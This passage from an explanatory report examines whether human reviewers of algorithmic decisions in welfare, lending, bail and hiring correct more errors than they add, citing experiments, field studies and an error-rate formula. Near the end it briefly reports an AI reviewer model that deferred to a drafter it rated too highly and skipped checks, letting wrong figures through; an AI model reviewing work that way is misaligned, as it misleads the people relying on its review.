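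The surveys also tested for selective adherence, or following advice mainly when it fits a stereotype. In the second survey, half the participants saw the lowest score assigned to a teacher with a Moroccan surname, El Amrani. Among participants of Dutch descent, 12.3 per cent followed the score and dismissed her, compared with 8.6 per cent when the teacher had a Dutch surname. This is weak evidence, because a gap this size could fairly easily arise by chance. Most of the gap also came from participants who thought consultants had produced the score. Among those who thought an algorithm had produced it, the figures were 11.6 and 10.6 per cent.

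The civil servants treated the teacher with the Moroccan surname more leniently than the other teachers. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc think the scandal had made the civil servants more alert to discrimination, but accept that some may have given the answer they thought would look better.

The surveys are good evidence that people don't follow a score merely because a computer produced it, but much weaker evidence of how a caseworker with 60 files to close by Friday would treat one. Each participant made one decision, with the contradictory evidence right next to the score. The teachers were fictional, so nobody can say whether the overrides were correct. If the scores had been 95 per cent accurate, most participants may well have dismissed the wrong teacher.

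Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that pilots and doctors defer more because they have used reliable automation for years. Civil servants might come to do the same as they get used to systems that are usually right.

### Recruiters with better and worse tools

A better tool made people work less in an experiment reported in Dell'Acqua's 2022 working paper, *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*. He hired 181 freelance recruiters to read 44 job applications each and decide which applicants were good enough at maths to interview for a software job. He built the applications from an international survey that tested people's maths, so he knew the right answers.

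Dell'Acqua randomly assigned the recruiters to work with no tool, a statistical model that was right about 75 per cent of the time, one that was right about 85 per cent, or a tool that supplied the correct answer. He told them how accurate their tool was, let them practise on the first twelve applications, and paid a bonus for accuracy.

| Tool | Recruiters followed it | Recruiters were right | Time per application |
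|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 72% | 20 seconds |
| 75% accurate | 53% | 75% | 30 seconds |
| 85% accurate | 74% | 74% | 19 seconds |
| Correct answers | 85% | 85% | 19 seconds |

Recruiters with the 85 per cent tool spent over a third less time on each application than those with the 75 per cent tool, which is strong evidence that they made less effort. The evidence that they decided less accurately is poor, because the one-point gap in correct decisions could easily be chance. Recruiters with the 75 per cent tool did better on a scale that also took their confidence into account, but the difference was barely statistically significant.

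Collins (2024) notes in *Human-AI collaboration* that the instructions also differed in wording. Recruiters read that the better tool had performed "very well" and made "a few mistakes", and that the weaker one had performed "well" and made "some mistakes". These words might have affected them more than the percentages. Collins doubts that the difference in accuracy would replicate.

He also points out that the better tool would have been right 85 per cent of the time if the recruiters had always followed its advice. On the published averages, they departed from that advice on about 26 of every 100 applications and gave 10 to 11 fewer right answers than the tool. This implies, as a rough estimate, that they corrected about 8 of its mistakes and overturned about 18 of its right answers.

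The same calculation for the weaker tool gives about 24 mistakes corrected and 23 correct answers changed to wrong ones per 100 applications. The tool made only 25 mistakes per 100, so its users would have had to catch nearly all of them. That seems unlikely, so these estimates should be treated as rough.

Students did no better in an autumn 2021 experiment that Sele and Chugunova describe in *Putting a Human in the Loop* on Oxford Law Blogs. The researchers asked 292 students at ETH Zurich to predict strangers' maths test results from short profiles. The students could get an estimate from a statistical model or from another person. The two sources were equally accurate and gave almost identical estimates.

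When students had to accept the model's estimate unchanged, 66 per cent chose to use the model. Letting them adjust the estimate raised that figure by 7 percentage points and made them more confident in their predictions, but their adjustments made the final estimates less accurate. They were less likely to adjust estimates with large errors than those with small errors, and tended to change them by less when they did. Adding a human reviewer may make people more comfortable with an organisation's software while making its decisions worse.

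In an opinion piece in The Parliament Magazine, researchers described another experiment in which people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations, even after several rounds and an explanation of how the algorithm worked.

### Advice that discriminates

Legislators also expect reviewers to stop discrimination. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (European Commission Joint Research Centre, 2024), Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues tested this on 1,411 HR and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. In summer 2023, each professional made twelve choices, each between two applicants for a job or a loan.

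The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed sums and decided how much of a borrowed amount to repay, so the researchers could pay the professionals according to how well an applicant they chose had performed. About a third of the professionals received no advice. The others saw grades from a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees. One version ignored gender and nationality, while the other used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers warned professionals who used the second version that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

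The professionals followed both versions equally often, so the warning did not make them noticeably more sceptical. Neither version influenced them much. Even when one applicant's overall grade was two points higher, they chose that applicant only about 55 per cent of the time. Most would have earned more by always following the model.

The advice still affected the professionals' choices. Those who received no advice favoured women. With the fair model this preference disappeared, and with the discriminatory model professionals favoured men instead. The discriminatory model also biased them against Italian applicants, while the fair model did not reduce nationality bias.

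EU Policy Lab (2025), the Commission's policy design team, concluded from the study that human oversight alone cannot prevent discrimination and may perpetuate it. The results support the first claim, but the second is harder to judge because the study had no comparison group of decisions made by the model alone. The professionals followed the discriminatory model so loosely that they probably discriminated less than it would have alone.

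The researchers also interviewed 13 of the participants, who saw their role as representing their employer and did not want to challenge its guidelines. This is a serious limitation if the employer's policy causes the discrimination. The interviewees also wanted clearer guidance on when to override a model, and feedback on whether their decisions had been right.

Wilson and colleagues at the University of Washington found a much larger effect in *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025). They had 528 people screen CVs with recommendations from a simulated AI system whose racial biases either resembled those of real language models or reversed them. When people saw no recommendations or unbiased ones, they chose equally qualified candidates of different races at about the same rate. When the system strongly favoured one group, they chose that group's candidates up to 90 per cent of the time.

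The two experiments may have produced such different results because Wilson's participants lost nothing by following the advice. If two candidates are equally good, a recommendation is a convenient way to choose between them, and nobody who looks at a single decision will find anything wrong with it. The discrimination appears only when many decisions are considered together, so even a careful reviewer who considers one file at a time is poorly placed to notice it.

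### Do overrides improve real decisions?

Field studies are more useful than experiments for judging overrides, because the people doing the overriding know the job and are affected by the results. *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2018) studied 15 firms that recruited for jobs similar to call-centre work. The firms introduced an online test that graded applicants green, yellow or red, but let managers hire whom they liked. Workers hired with the help of the test stayed about 15 per cent longer than those hired without it.

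Managers who often chose yellow applicants over available green ones ended up with staff who left sooner. Firms sometimes hired the passed-over green applicants later, and they tended to stay longer than the yellow applicants chosen first. A manager might reasonably accept shorter service from a more productive worker, but the researchers found no sign that the yellow applicants chosen over green ones were more productive.

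Bail judges also did badly on average, with some exceptions. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, examined judges' overrides of an algorithm that predicted whether defendants would commit misconduct before trial. A court, like a lender, never learns how a person it turned down would have behaved, so the researchers had to estimate this statistically. They found that 90 per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most of their overrides were no better than random. The other 10 per cent beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness.

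Overrides can also favour some groups over others. Kentucky made risk scores compulsory in bail decisions in 2011, and Stevenson studied the results in 2018. According to Alon-Barkat and Busuioc's summary, judges accepted low scores for white defendants more readily than similar scores for black defendants. The scores led judges to release more people at first, but this effect almost disappeared within a few years.

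The best evidence in favour of human reviewers comes from a software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Staff there who take calls about possible child neglect or abuse see a score that predicts whether the child will later be removed from home, and then decide whether the county should investigate. For a time the software miscalculated some scores, and the staff did not know. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) found that staff were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even where overriding it required a supervisor's approval.

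The study shows that experienced staff can resist a faulty score without being warned about it. It does not prove that they made the right decision about each child, since the researchers could compare the faulty score only with the one the software should have produced. Green mentions the finding in a single sentence, which seems too little given that the study is the closest this research comes to a natural test of human review.

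HIIG, an internet research institute in Berlin, argues from a case study that human judgement is indispensable in ambiguous credit decisions. *Machine + Man* (Costello, Down and Mehta, 2020) tested a version of this idea with suppliers that let business customers pay later. Suppliers randomly chosen to be able to adjust a credit model's recommendations later had lower credit risk than those that could not.

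Discretion worked out less well at a large European bank, according to Berg, Puri and Rocholl's (2020) study of more than 240,000 loan applications. Loan officers had discretion in practice because they entered applicants' data into the bank's rating model, but their pay rewarded loan volume, which gave them a reason to misuse that discretion. When an application failed, they often changed the data and tried again until it passed. Loans that had needed more attempts were more likely to default.

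Scores can make human reviewers work harder. In a randomised trial at a bank in Colombia, Paravisini and Schoar (2013) found that credit committees put more effort into small-business loan applications when they expected to see a score. They may have done so because the score would let others check their judgement.

### What the successful reviewers had

The people whose overrides helped usually had information the software lacked. Allegheny's staff had heard the caller describe the child's situation and could look up the family's records themselves. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang found signs that the best judges made more use of relevant information that was unavailable to the algorithm. A supplier may hear that a customer has just lost its biggest contract, months before the loss affects any credit data.

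By contrast, Dell'Acqua's recruiters and the ETH students had little more than a short profile to work with. So when they departed from the advice, they were relying mostly on their own reading of data the model had already used, and the model's predictions from that data were more accurate than theirs.

Extra information is not enough. The managers in Hoffman, Kahn and Li's study also learned things from interviews that the test could not measure, but they still made worse choices. An interview shows whether someone is likeable, which may have little to do with how long they will stay. The successful judges were less likely than the others to overreact to striking facts. A loan officer needs similar restraint, changing a refusal on proof that an unpaid bill belongs to somebody else but not because the applicant has a firm handshake.

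Dell'Acqua found that recruiters who described themselves as experienced did better than less experienced recruiters with the tool that was 75 per cent accurate, but worse with the tool that gave correct answers. The experienced recruiters were more willing to rely on their own judgement, which helped only when the tool made mistakes.

### The average of 106 experiments

*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a meta-analysis in Nature Human Behaviour, combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. That shortfall was fairly small, at a little under a quarter of a standard deviation.

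Across the experiments, people and AI together tended to do better than people alone when people were better at the task than the AI, but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. In one experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73 per cent of the time, people 55 per cent, and the two together 69 per cent. In another, on identifying birds in photographs, people were right 81 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent, and the two together 90 per cent. People who know more about a task are presumably also better at recognising when the AI is wrong.

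A lender cannot assume that the average applies to its own decisions. The meta-analysis compares each combination of person and AI with whichever of the two performed better alone. This matches the lender's choice between software with and without reviewers only if the software is better than the officers. Most of the experiments were also short and artificial, and their AI systems are now several years old. A newer system may make fewer errors, but the remaining errors may be harder for people to spot.

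### When a person decides and software checks the documents

In most of these experiments, software suggests an answer and a person decides whether to accept it. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026), the software instead looks for evidence in court files. When people sued over a debt do not respond, the court can grant the creditor's claim by default. Only 6 per cent of defendants in Los Angeles debt collection cases respond, so in the remaining cases someone at the court is the only person likely to notice a mistake.

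The researchers estimate that the court's attorneys spend about four minutes on each case, checking more than a dozen requirements. The team audited 188 cases in which the court had granted a default judgment to a company that buys old debts. They found that the court should have refused judgment in 4 per cent because of serious defects, such as a debt too old to sue over. The court should have reduced the amount in another 10 per cent, and 32 per cent contained errors that the creditor should have corrected first. Human review was a weak safeguard in this court even though the attorneys had no software to defer to.

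The new system uses a large language model, GPT-4.1, to search case files, which average 55 pages. For each legal requirement, it recommends an answer and quotes the passages that support it. The team tested it on 66 law students, who reviewed twelve cases each, with or without the system.

Students who used the system were right on about 94 per cent of the requirements, compared with about 88 per cent for students without it, and took 26 per cent less time. They also did slightly better than the system alone on six of the seven requirements, though this could be chance. They caught most of the system's mistakes, but accepted some wrong recommendations on points that students without it got right.

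The system helped students more with some tasks than others. Students without it rejected about 8 of the 11 claims that should have failed completely, and students with it rejected about 9, too small a difference to mean much. Students with the system were much better at noticing when a creditor had asked for more than its original claim allowed, catching 17 of 18 cases, compared with 11 for students without it.

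Unlike court staff, the students were new to the work, but they had up to ten minutes per case and an explicit checklist. Worledge and colleagues acknowledge that the extra time and the checklist made the students without the system unusually good reviewers. Court staff might therefore gain more from the system than the students did, or they might accept its recommendations because they are too rushed to read the quotations.

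The arrangement probably worked because checking a quotation is much quicker than searching 55 pages for it. A loan officer cannot check a score of 91 this way, since no single line in the file shows that it is correct. But a bank could use similar software to point officers to evidence, such as a payment record with the wrong date of birth, and leave the conclusion to them.

### How far laboratory results apply

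Defenders of human review can fairly object that many laboratory experiments remove the reviewer's main advantage, which is the ability to draw on information the model lacks. The researcher has to know the right answer and usually puts everything relevant on the screen. A participant cannot phone the applicant, ask for a payslip or remember a similar case from last year. If the model already uses the available information well, a person can add little except mistakes. On this view, Dell'Acqua showed that recruiters cannot beat a statistical model at its own task, but this is little evidence about an officer who can find out that a debt belongs to someone else.

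The objection is strong, and the Allegheny study supports it. The laboratory experiments do not show that human review cannot work. However, many real reviewers work under much the same restrictions as the participants. An employee who approves 400 refusals a day will not have time to telephone anyone. Polish clerks hardly ever changed a jobseeker's profile, even though they met the jobseeker in person.

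Reviewers can also perform better in experiments than they would at work. The imperfect tools in Dell'Acqua's experiment were wrong in 15 or 25 per cent of cases, often enough to keep some people alert, and the work lasted about an hour. An officer whose software is wrong in only 2 per cent of cases has to stay attentive for years, with fewer errors to keep them alert.

### Green's survey and his alternative

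Legislators have largely assumed that reviewers will perform well. Green surveyed 41 laws, bills, guidance documents and other policies on human oversight of algorithms in government. Of these, 20 restrict solely automated decisions, 14 emphasise human discretion, and 7 call for "meaningful" human involvement without defining it precisely. He found no policy requiring agencies to test how well people work with an algorithm before adopting it.

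Ten of the documents in the survey concern American risk assessment tools that Green chose because they are controversial, so the sample is not representative. But nearly half of the documents are laws or bills modelled on or similar to Article 22, so the lack of any testing requirement is a real gap.

Green thinks reviewers face an almost impossible task, because judging whether a particular prediction is wrong can be harder than making one. But he rejects the conclusion that agencies should simply remove reviewers, so a lender cannot fairly cite him to support full automation.

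Green would require agencies to justify an algorithm before using it, which he calls institutional oversight, and to show that any human reviewer they propose is effective. He suggests testing the arrangement cheaply with members of the public first, to find obvious problems, and then with the agency's own staff. After adoption, the agency would keep tracking overrides, for example to see whether staff override the algorithm more often for one racial group than another.

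Green models the public approval on a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that requires city departments to get the council's approval before they use surveillance technology. Council members can ask why an agency has no statistics, even though they may not be able to judge the statistics themselves.

When an algorithm is untrustworthy or a decision needs much discretion, Green would by default leave the decision mainly or entirely to people unless research shows that the algorithm helps. But he does not ask the agency to show that its staff decide well without the algorithm, although the Los Angeles audit found that they may not. An agency following his proposal should therefore test staff alone, software alone, and the two together on the same files.

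Green wrote about governments, whereas a private lender has no council to approve its software. The lender could still run the tests on its own officers, using old files where it later learned that a debt attributed to the applicant belonged to someone else.

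## When a human check reduces errors

An organisation can work out whether its reviewers prevent more wrong decisions than they cause by testing them on files with known answers. It needs three figures. The machine error rate (e) is the share of the software's outputs that are wrong. The detection rate (d) is the share of those that the reviewer notices and corrects. The false override rate (f) is the share of correct outputs that the reviewer changes into wrong ones.

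### The condition for yes-or-no decisions

When the only possible outcomes are to grant or to refuse, overriding a wrong output always makes it right, and overriding a correct one always makes it wrong. The errors left after review are therefore the ones the reviewer missed plus the ones the reviewer added. As a share of all decisions, they come to:

e(1 − d) + (1 − e)f

Without review, a share e of the system's outputs are wrong. A reviewer corrects a share d of the wrong outputs but also changes a share f of the correct ones to wrong ones. Review therefore lowers the error rate only if e × d, the errors corrected, is greater than (1 − e) × f, the errors added. That is, d/f must exceed (1 − e)/e, the number of correct outputs for each wrong one.

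| Machine error rate (e) | d/f must exceed | Highest tolerable f if d is 40% |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4 | 10% |
| 5% | 19 | 2.1% |
| 1% | 99 | 0.4% |

If the software is wrong a fifth of the time, a reviewer who catches 40 per cent of its mistakes reduces the total number of errors only if they wrongly change fewer than one in ten correct outputs. If the software is wrong only 1 per cent of the time, the limit is about one in 250. Better software therefore makes it harder to justify having people review every decision.

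The benefit of human review does not justify keeping poor software. If reviewers correct 40 per cent of wrong decisions (d) and wrongly change 2 per cent of correct ones (f), review lowers a 20 per cent error rate to 13.6 per cent. That is still far higher than the error rate of unreviewed software that is wrong 1 per cent of the time.

### One hundred thousand benefit decisions

Suppose a welfare agency's software makes 100,000 decisions a year and gets 5,000 of them wrong. It refuses 20,000 claims, 4,000 of them wrongly. As before, the agency's reviewers have a d of 40 per cent and an f of 2 per cent. For simplicity, assume that these rates stay the same whichever files the reviewers read.

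| Files reviewed | Errors corrected | Errors added | Wrong decisions left | Of which wrongful refusals | Hours at 15 minutes a file |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 5,000 | 4,000 | 0 |
| All 100,000 | 2,000 | 1,900 | 4,900 | 3,980 | 25,000 |
| The 20,000 refusals | 1,600 | 320 | 3,720 | 2,400 | 5,000 |

Reviewing every decision takes about 15 full-time staff and removes 100 errors, or one for every 250 hours of work. Reviewing only the refusals takes about three staff and removes 1,280 errors, or one for every four hours.

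Review has such different results for the two groups of files because one refusal in five is wrong, but only one grant in 80 is. The reviewers' d/f is 20, well above the 4 they need for refusals but far below the 79 they need for grants. When they review grants, they stop 400 wrongful payments but refuse 1,580 people who were entitled to the money. An agency that reviewed every file would make almost as many wrongful refusals in a year as it would with no reviewers.

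In practice, d and f would vary. People tend to miss a larger share of mistakes when mistakes are rare, so reviewers would probably do even worse on the grants than the table suggests. But wrongful refusals may be harder to spot than wrongful grants if the evidence that would have helped the claimant never reached the file.

### How ready a reviewer should be to override

An agency might raise d by telling its reviewers to be more suspicious of the software, but they would then also spoil more correct outputs. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies signal detection theory, from psychology, to people overseeing software. The theory distinguishes between how well reviewers can tell wrong outputs from right ones and how much evidence they want before overriding. Reviewers who are simply more suspicious want less evidence, without being better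 at telling which outputs are wrong.

In the theory's standard model, a reviewer with a d of 40 per cent and an f of 2 per cent who became suspicious enough to catch 60 per cent of mistakes would also wrongly change about 6.1 per cent of correct outputs. If all the agency's reviewers did this across all 100,000 files, wrong decisions would rise from 4,900 to about 7,800. If they instead became more cautious and caught only 20 per cent of mistakes, half as many as before, f would fall to about 0.4 per cent and wrong decisions would fall to about 4,400.

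*Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), a paper on testing how well people work with AI, gives a formula for how strong the evidence should be before a reviewer overrides an output. If 5 per cent of outputs are wrong, and overriding a correct output is as bad as accepting a wrong one, the evidence should be at least 19 times as likely to appear when the output is wrong as when it is right. A different date of birth on the debt record would probably meet that standard.

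A reviewer can catch many mistakes without significantly improving accuracy. *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (2026) reports an experiment in which AI models reviewed an AI model's answers. A model reviewing its own answers caught a larger share of mistakes than any other reviewer, but it also rejected 35 per cent of the correct answers, and accuracy did not improve significantly. A reviewer from another model family caught fewer mistakes but produced the only significant gain in accuracy.

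The self-reviewing model did little harm only because it repeated its original answer in 15 of the 18 cases where it was told to revise a correct one. If it had changed all 18, it would have done worse than with no review. A loan officer's override usually takes effect, so an officer who rejected correct outputs as readily would do much more damage.

### When one kind of error is worse

The condition so far treats a wrongful refusal and a wrongful grant as equally bad. If they are not, correcting a refusal saves the cost of a wrongful refusal, while a false override adds the cost of a wrongful grant. For a review of refusals, the condition becomes:

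d/f > (1 − e)/e × (cost of a wrongful grant ÷ cost of a wrongful refusal)

Here e is the error rate among the refusals. For a review of grants, the two costs swap places.

Suppose the welfare agency considers a wrongful refusal five times as bad as a wrongful grant. The ratio its reviewers need then falls from 4 to 0.8 for refusals and rises from 79 to 395 for grants. A reviewer who overrode refusals by tossing a coin would have a ratio of 1, which is enough to meet the requirement for refusals. When the required ratio falls below 1, the agency would do better to grant all the refused claims than to leave them as they are. Its software is refusing too many people, and the agency should change the rule or threshold before hiring reviewers.

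A lender that considers only its own losses reaches the opposite result. In the earlier example with the lower threshold, the software refused 150 applicants, 90 of them wrongly, and a default cost the lender ten times as much as a lost customer. An officer reviewing those refusals needs a d/f above 0.67 to reduce the number of errors, but above 6.7 to save the lender money.

Reviewers also have to be paid. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (Lonkar, 2026) derives a rule that an uncertain item is worth sending to a person if the fall in the error rate, multiplied by the loss from an error, is greater than the cost of the review. At the agency, reviewing refusals lowers their error rate by 6.4 percentage points, so a nine-euro review is worthwhile if an average error causes more than about 140 euros of harm. The harm from wrongly refusing a benefit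 claim would often be well above that, but the harm from wrongly refusing the 80-euro shoe purchase would probably be below it.

### Why an override rate proves little

Organisations often defend or criticise a review by citing how often reviewers disagree with the software. That rate is e × d + (1 − e) × f, where e is the share of the software's decisions that are wrong, d is the share of those wrong decisions that reviewers override, and f is the share of correct decisions that they override. The rate therefore mixes good overrides with bad ones and depends on how often the software is wrong.

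Suppose reviewers at each of two agencies override 0.5 per cent of their software's outputs. One agency's software is wrong 0.5 per cent of the time, so its reviewers may have caught every mistake and changed nothing else. The other's is wrong 20 per cent of the time, so its reviewers have caught at most one mistake in 40, which is negligent. Even at the agency with the better software, the reviewers could have overridden only correct outputs, which would have doubled the error rate to 1 per cent.

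*Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), by the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, cites an audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence. Police officers followed the system's assessment in 95 per cent of cases. This is a good reason to investigate whether they defer to it too readily, but careful officers would also follow it that often if it were wrong 5 per cent of the time.

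Comparing the override rate with the measured error rate is a better indicator of whether people are reviewing the output. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, proposes this as one of the checks on human review of AI in software security, and adds that someone who never overrides a machine with a non-zero error rate is not reviewing. That is too strict for individuals. If one output in 1,000 is wrong, an officer who reads 500 files a year will see a mistake about once every two years. The comparison is fairer for a whole team over a long period.

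### Measuring detection and false overrides

**Seeded errors.** An agency can plant files with known mistakes in its reviewers' queue and count how many the reviewers correct. Airport security does this with Threat Image Projection, which inserts pictures of fictional weapons into X-ray screening at unpredictable intervals and immediately tells screeners whether they caught each one. *Human review*, part of an audit toolkit from the UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, suggests similar "mystery shopping" exercises, which give reviewers deliberately misleading information. The agency must use invented claimants or stop the planted refusals before they reach anyone.

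A test that plants errors for human reviewers to catch must also include correct outputs that look odd. Otherwise, as *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* points out, reviewers can score well by rejecting anything that looks unusual.

The test needs many files. Suppose reviewers correct 80 of 200 planted mistakes and wrongly change 20 of 1,000 correct outputs. The estimated d/f is 20, but with samples of this size the true ratio could easily be from 13 to 32. That is precise enough to show that these reviewers should read refusals with a 20 per cent error rate, but not whether they should read files with a 5 per cent error rate, where they need a ratio above 19.

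An agency can get a **blind second decision** by having another officer decide the same file without seeing the software's output or the first reviewer's conclusion. Comparing the two decisions across many files shows how much the output influences reviewers. Suppose the software got 100 files wrong. If officers who never saw its output decide 70 of them correctly, and reviewers who did see it decide only 40 correctly, showing the output probably prevented about 30 corrections. Someone senior has to settle the cases where the officers disagree, because either could be wrong.

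**Audits of random samples.** Planted errors show how reviewers handle mistakes that somebody anticipated. To learn about the software's actual mistakes, the agency has to investigate a random sample of its decisions thoroughly, including those reviewers left unchanged. Such an audit can estimate e, d and f together. It should also report f, the rate of false overrides, for each officer, because an average of 2 per cent could mean that nine officers never override a correct output and a tenth overrides one in five. The ICO addresses this problem when it asks for a way to overturn the decisions of "one rogue human reviewer".

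An audit can also support the case for having no reviewers. *Counting the Bandages* (2026), a paper on measuring the time that AI saves, suggests dividing three by the highest acceptable error rate to find how many audits without a single error would justify claiming that no review is needed. To show an error rate of no more than 0.5 per cent among its grants, the agency needs about 600 clean audits. For 0.1 per cent, Lonkar gives 2,995.

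Both calculations assume that the audited files are independent. Six hundred claims that one office processed in the same week under the same instructions are much weaker evidence than 600 from across the country.

As the EDPS points out, audits usually happen after the decision has taken effect, and they don't help people whose files were left out of the sample. An agency can use audits to decide which files need review before a decision takes effect, but they are a poor substitute for that review.

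### What makes a reviewer useful

The gain from review is e × d − (1 − e) × f. An organisation can increase it by sending reviewers files that are more likely to contain mistakes (raising e), helping them catch more of those mistakes (raising d), or helping them spoil fewer correct outputs (lowering f). Ghanem lists working conditions for effective review and gives each an indicator that an auditor could check. The proposal is conceptual and includes no new experiment. Most of it applies equally well to credit or welfare. The table combines some of Ghanem's indicators with others that follow from the formula.

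| Condition | What it changes | What an auditor could check |
|---|---|---|
| Information the software lacks | Raises d, lowers f | Whether overrides rest on such information |
| A judgement recorded before the output appears | Raises d | The share of decisions with such a record, and how often it differs from the output |
| Enough time | Raises d | Typical review time and the length of the queue |
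| Authority without penalty | Raises d | What happened to staff after they overrode the software |
| Files chosen by risk | Raises e in the files under review | Error rates in reviewed and unreviewed files |
| Feedback on results | Raises d, lowers f | Results on seeded errors over time |

Information is useful only if the reviewer looks at it. *Counting the Bandages* tested an AI model that reviewed briefs containing figures. When the model thought too highly of whoever had drafted the briefs, a wrong figure reached the client in 22.5 per cent of them instead of none. The model corrected the mistake in all 20 reviews where it looked up a line exposing it, and all 16 mistakes that got through were in reviews where it never looked. One AI model is weak evidence about people, but the result suggests that an agency should check both that payslips are in the file and that its officers open them.

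Good information can also reduce false overrides. When Worledge and colleagues gave law students quotations from court files, the students improved mainly by raising fewer unfounded objections, and there was no sign that they missed more real defects.

Recording a judgement before seeing the software's answer should help because a reviewer who has already concluded that a claimant qualifies has to notice when the software's answer differs. The EDPS reports that some radiology departments encourage doctors to work this way. Reaching an independent view takes longer than checking a proposed answer, so an agency could ask for a full first judgement only in the riskiest files. It could also hide details that might sway the reviewer, such as the software's confidence score. In research on AI code review that *Counting the Bandages* cites, removing misleading labels restored detection, but warning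 the reviewer about them did not.

*Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a paper on governing AI output where mistakes have severe consequences, tests the time condition by comparing the hours available with the number of files multiplied by the time each one needs. If the welfare agency has 5,000 hours for 100,000 files that need 15 minutes each, it has only a fifth of the time required. Its staff can either leave 80,000 files unread or spend three minutes on every file, and either choice lowers d.

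Authority affects d because a mistake that a reviewer notices but doesn't correct counts as undetected. The EDPS reports that local managers in some Polish employment offices discouraged or prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from above. Training clerks better would have done little to raise d in those offices.

An agency that chooses files for human review by risk should look for signs that the software is wrong, which may have little to do with how risky the person seems. For example, an officer needs to review a loan application with conflicting income records, but a very low score may already make the decision clear. Scores close to the threshold are also worth reviewing. The agency also has to keep auditing a few randomly chosen files from the rest, or it will never find out which mistakes its selection method misses.

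Feedback is hardest to provide in lending, because no one learns whether a refused applicant would have repaid. Officers can still see how their overrides turned out and how well they did on planted files. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) warn in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that working with AI can also erode the expertise people need to oversee it. Ghanem proposes scheduling regular practice without the software and measuring how many planted faults reviewers catch unaided.

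### Choosing files in the US food-aid programme

A recent simulation examines how to choose what reviewers read in cases from the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), which helps low-income households in the United States buy food. From October 2027, states whose payment error rate is 6 per cent or more will have to pay part of the cost of benefits. The rate is the sum of overpayments and underpayments as a share of all benefits. States can lower it by having experienced staff check cases before payment, but they cannot afford to check every part of every case.

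Chohlas-Wood (2026), in *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI*, used official audit records to compare three ways of directing these checks:

- **Risk scores.** A statistical model ranks cases by how likely they are to contain an error, and staff check the same parts of each one, such as earned income. Each part takes ten minutes, and staff have a 50 per cent chance of correcting the errors in it.
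- **AI flags.** A language model reads the documents and points to a possible discrepancy. Checking a flag takes five minutes, and staff correct a real error 80 per cent of the time.
- **Both.** Staff check the flags first, starting with the riskiest cases, and then search cases without flags.

Combined review brought the payment error rate below 6 per cent in 26 of the 27 jurisdictions where it had started at or above that level. Risk scores alone did so in 25, and AI flags alone in 19. Where both combined review and risk scores succeeded, risk scores alone typically took about seven times as much of reviewers' time as combined review.

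The advantage came largely from showing staff where to look within a case. Even when the simulated risk scores identified exactly which cases contained an error, relying on them alone cost three times as much as combined review. However, the simulated AI could not flag unreported income. In Massachusetts, it had found every error it could before the state reached the target, so the state could reach it only with ordinary checks.

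These results depend on assumed success rates, since nobody has yet shown that AI can find SNAP errors this reliably. If ordinary checks succeeded 80 per cent of the time instead of 50, risk scores alone would cost 2.8 times as much as combined review.

The simulated reviewers also never spoil a correct payment (f is zero), so extra review can never make payments less accurate. Real reviewers would make some false changes, and they could also replace one wrong amount with another, which cannot happen in a yes-or-no decision. Allowing for these mistakes would probably favour the flags. Four in five flags point to a real error, so a reviewer checking them needs a d/f of only 0.25, while ordinary checks involve far more correct entries that a reviewer could spoil. That might not hold if false flags persuaded staff to change payments that were right.

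The audit records cover only households that received benefits, so the simulation cannot show what would happen to people whom the state wrongly turned away. Chohlas-Wood acknowledges this and warns that the checks might delay payments or lead to burdensome requests for documents. A state could meet its 6 per cent target this way and still leave hungry applicants worse off.

### Errors that these rates miss

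All three rates can be measured only if somebody can establish the right answer. Two auditors may read the same file and disagree about whether a claimant's flatmate is her partner or her lodger. If they agree that 3 per cent of the software's outputs were wrong but cannot agree about another 4 per cent, e lies between 3 and 7 per cent, and the d/f that reviewers need lies between 13 and 32. An agency whose reviewers have a ratio of 20 could not tell whether they were helping. Lonkar sensibly recommends keeping the original judgements and marking such cases as ambiguous. The agency can then report its results with and without those cases.

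People and software may also make the same mistakes, often because they rely on the same faulty record. Ghanem suggests measuring this by comparing how often reviewers miss the software's mistakes with how often they miss mistakes planted independently. If they miss 80 per cent of the software's mistakes and 60 per cent of the planted ones, the ratio is 1.33. Any ratio above 1 means the reviewers' failures overlap with the software's. In the welfare example, the true d would be 20 per cent instead of 40. Reviewing the refusals would then correct 800 errors instead of 1,600, and the net gain would fall from 1,280 to 480. A phone call to the claimant is more likely to expose such errors than another look at the same record.

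A faulty rule is even worse, because the auditors may apply the same rule. An audit that checked only Robodebt's arithmetic would have estimated e to be close to zero.

Gaube and colleagues therefore recommend a separate layer of oversight, in which people monitor results across many cases and can redesign or retrain the system. In a welfare agency, these people would read tribunal decisions, compare refusal rates between groups, and have a lawyer check the rules against the statute. They would need the authority to suspend a rule for everyone.

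## Reasons for a human decision other than accuracy, and review on request

Suppose a welfare agency tests its human reviewers and finds that they cause as much harm by adding mistakes as they prevent by correcting them. The agency could dismiss the reviewers and spend the money on better software. Whether it should do so depends on whether it owes rejected applicants a human decision for some reason other than accuracy.

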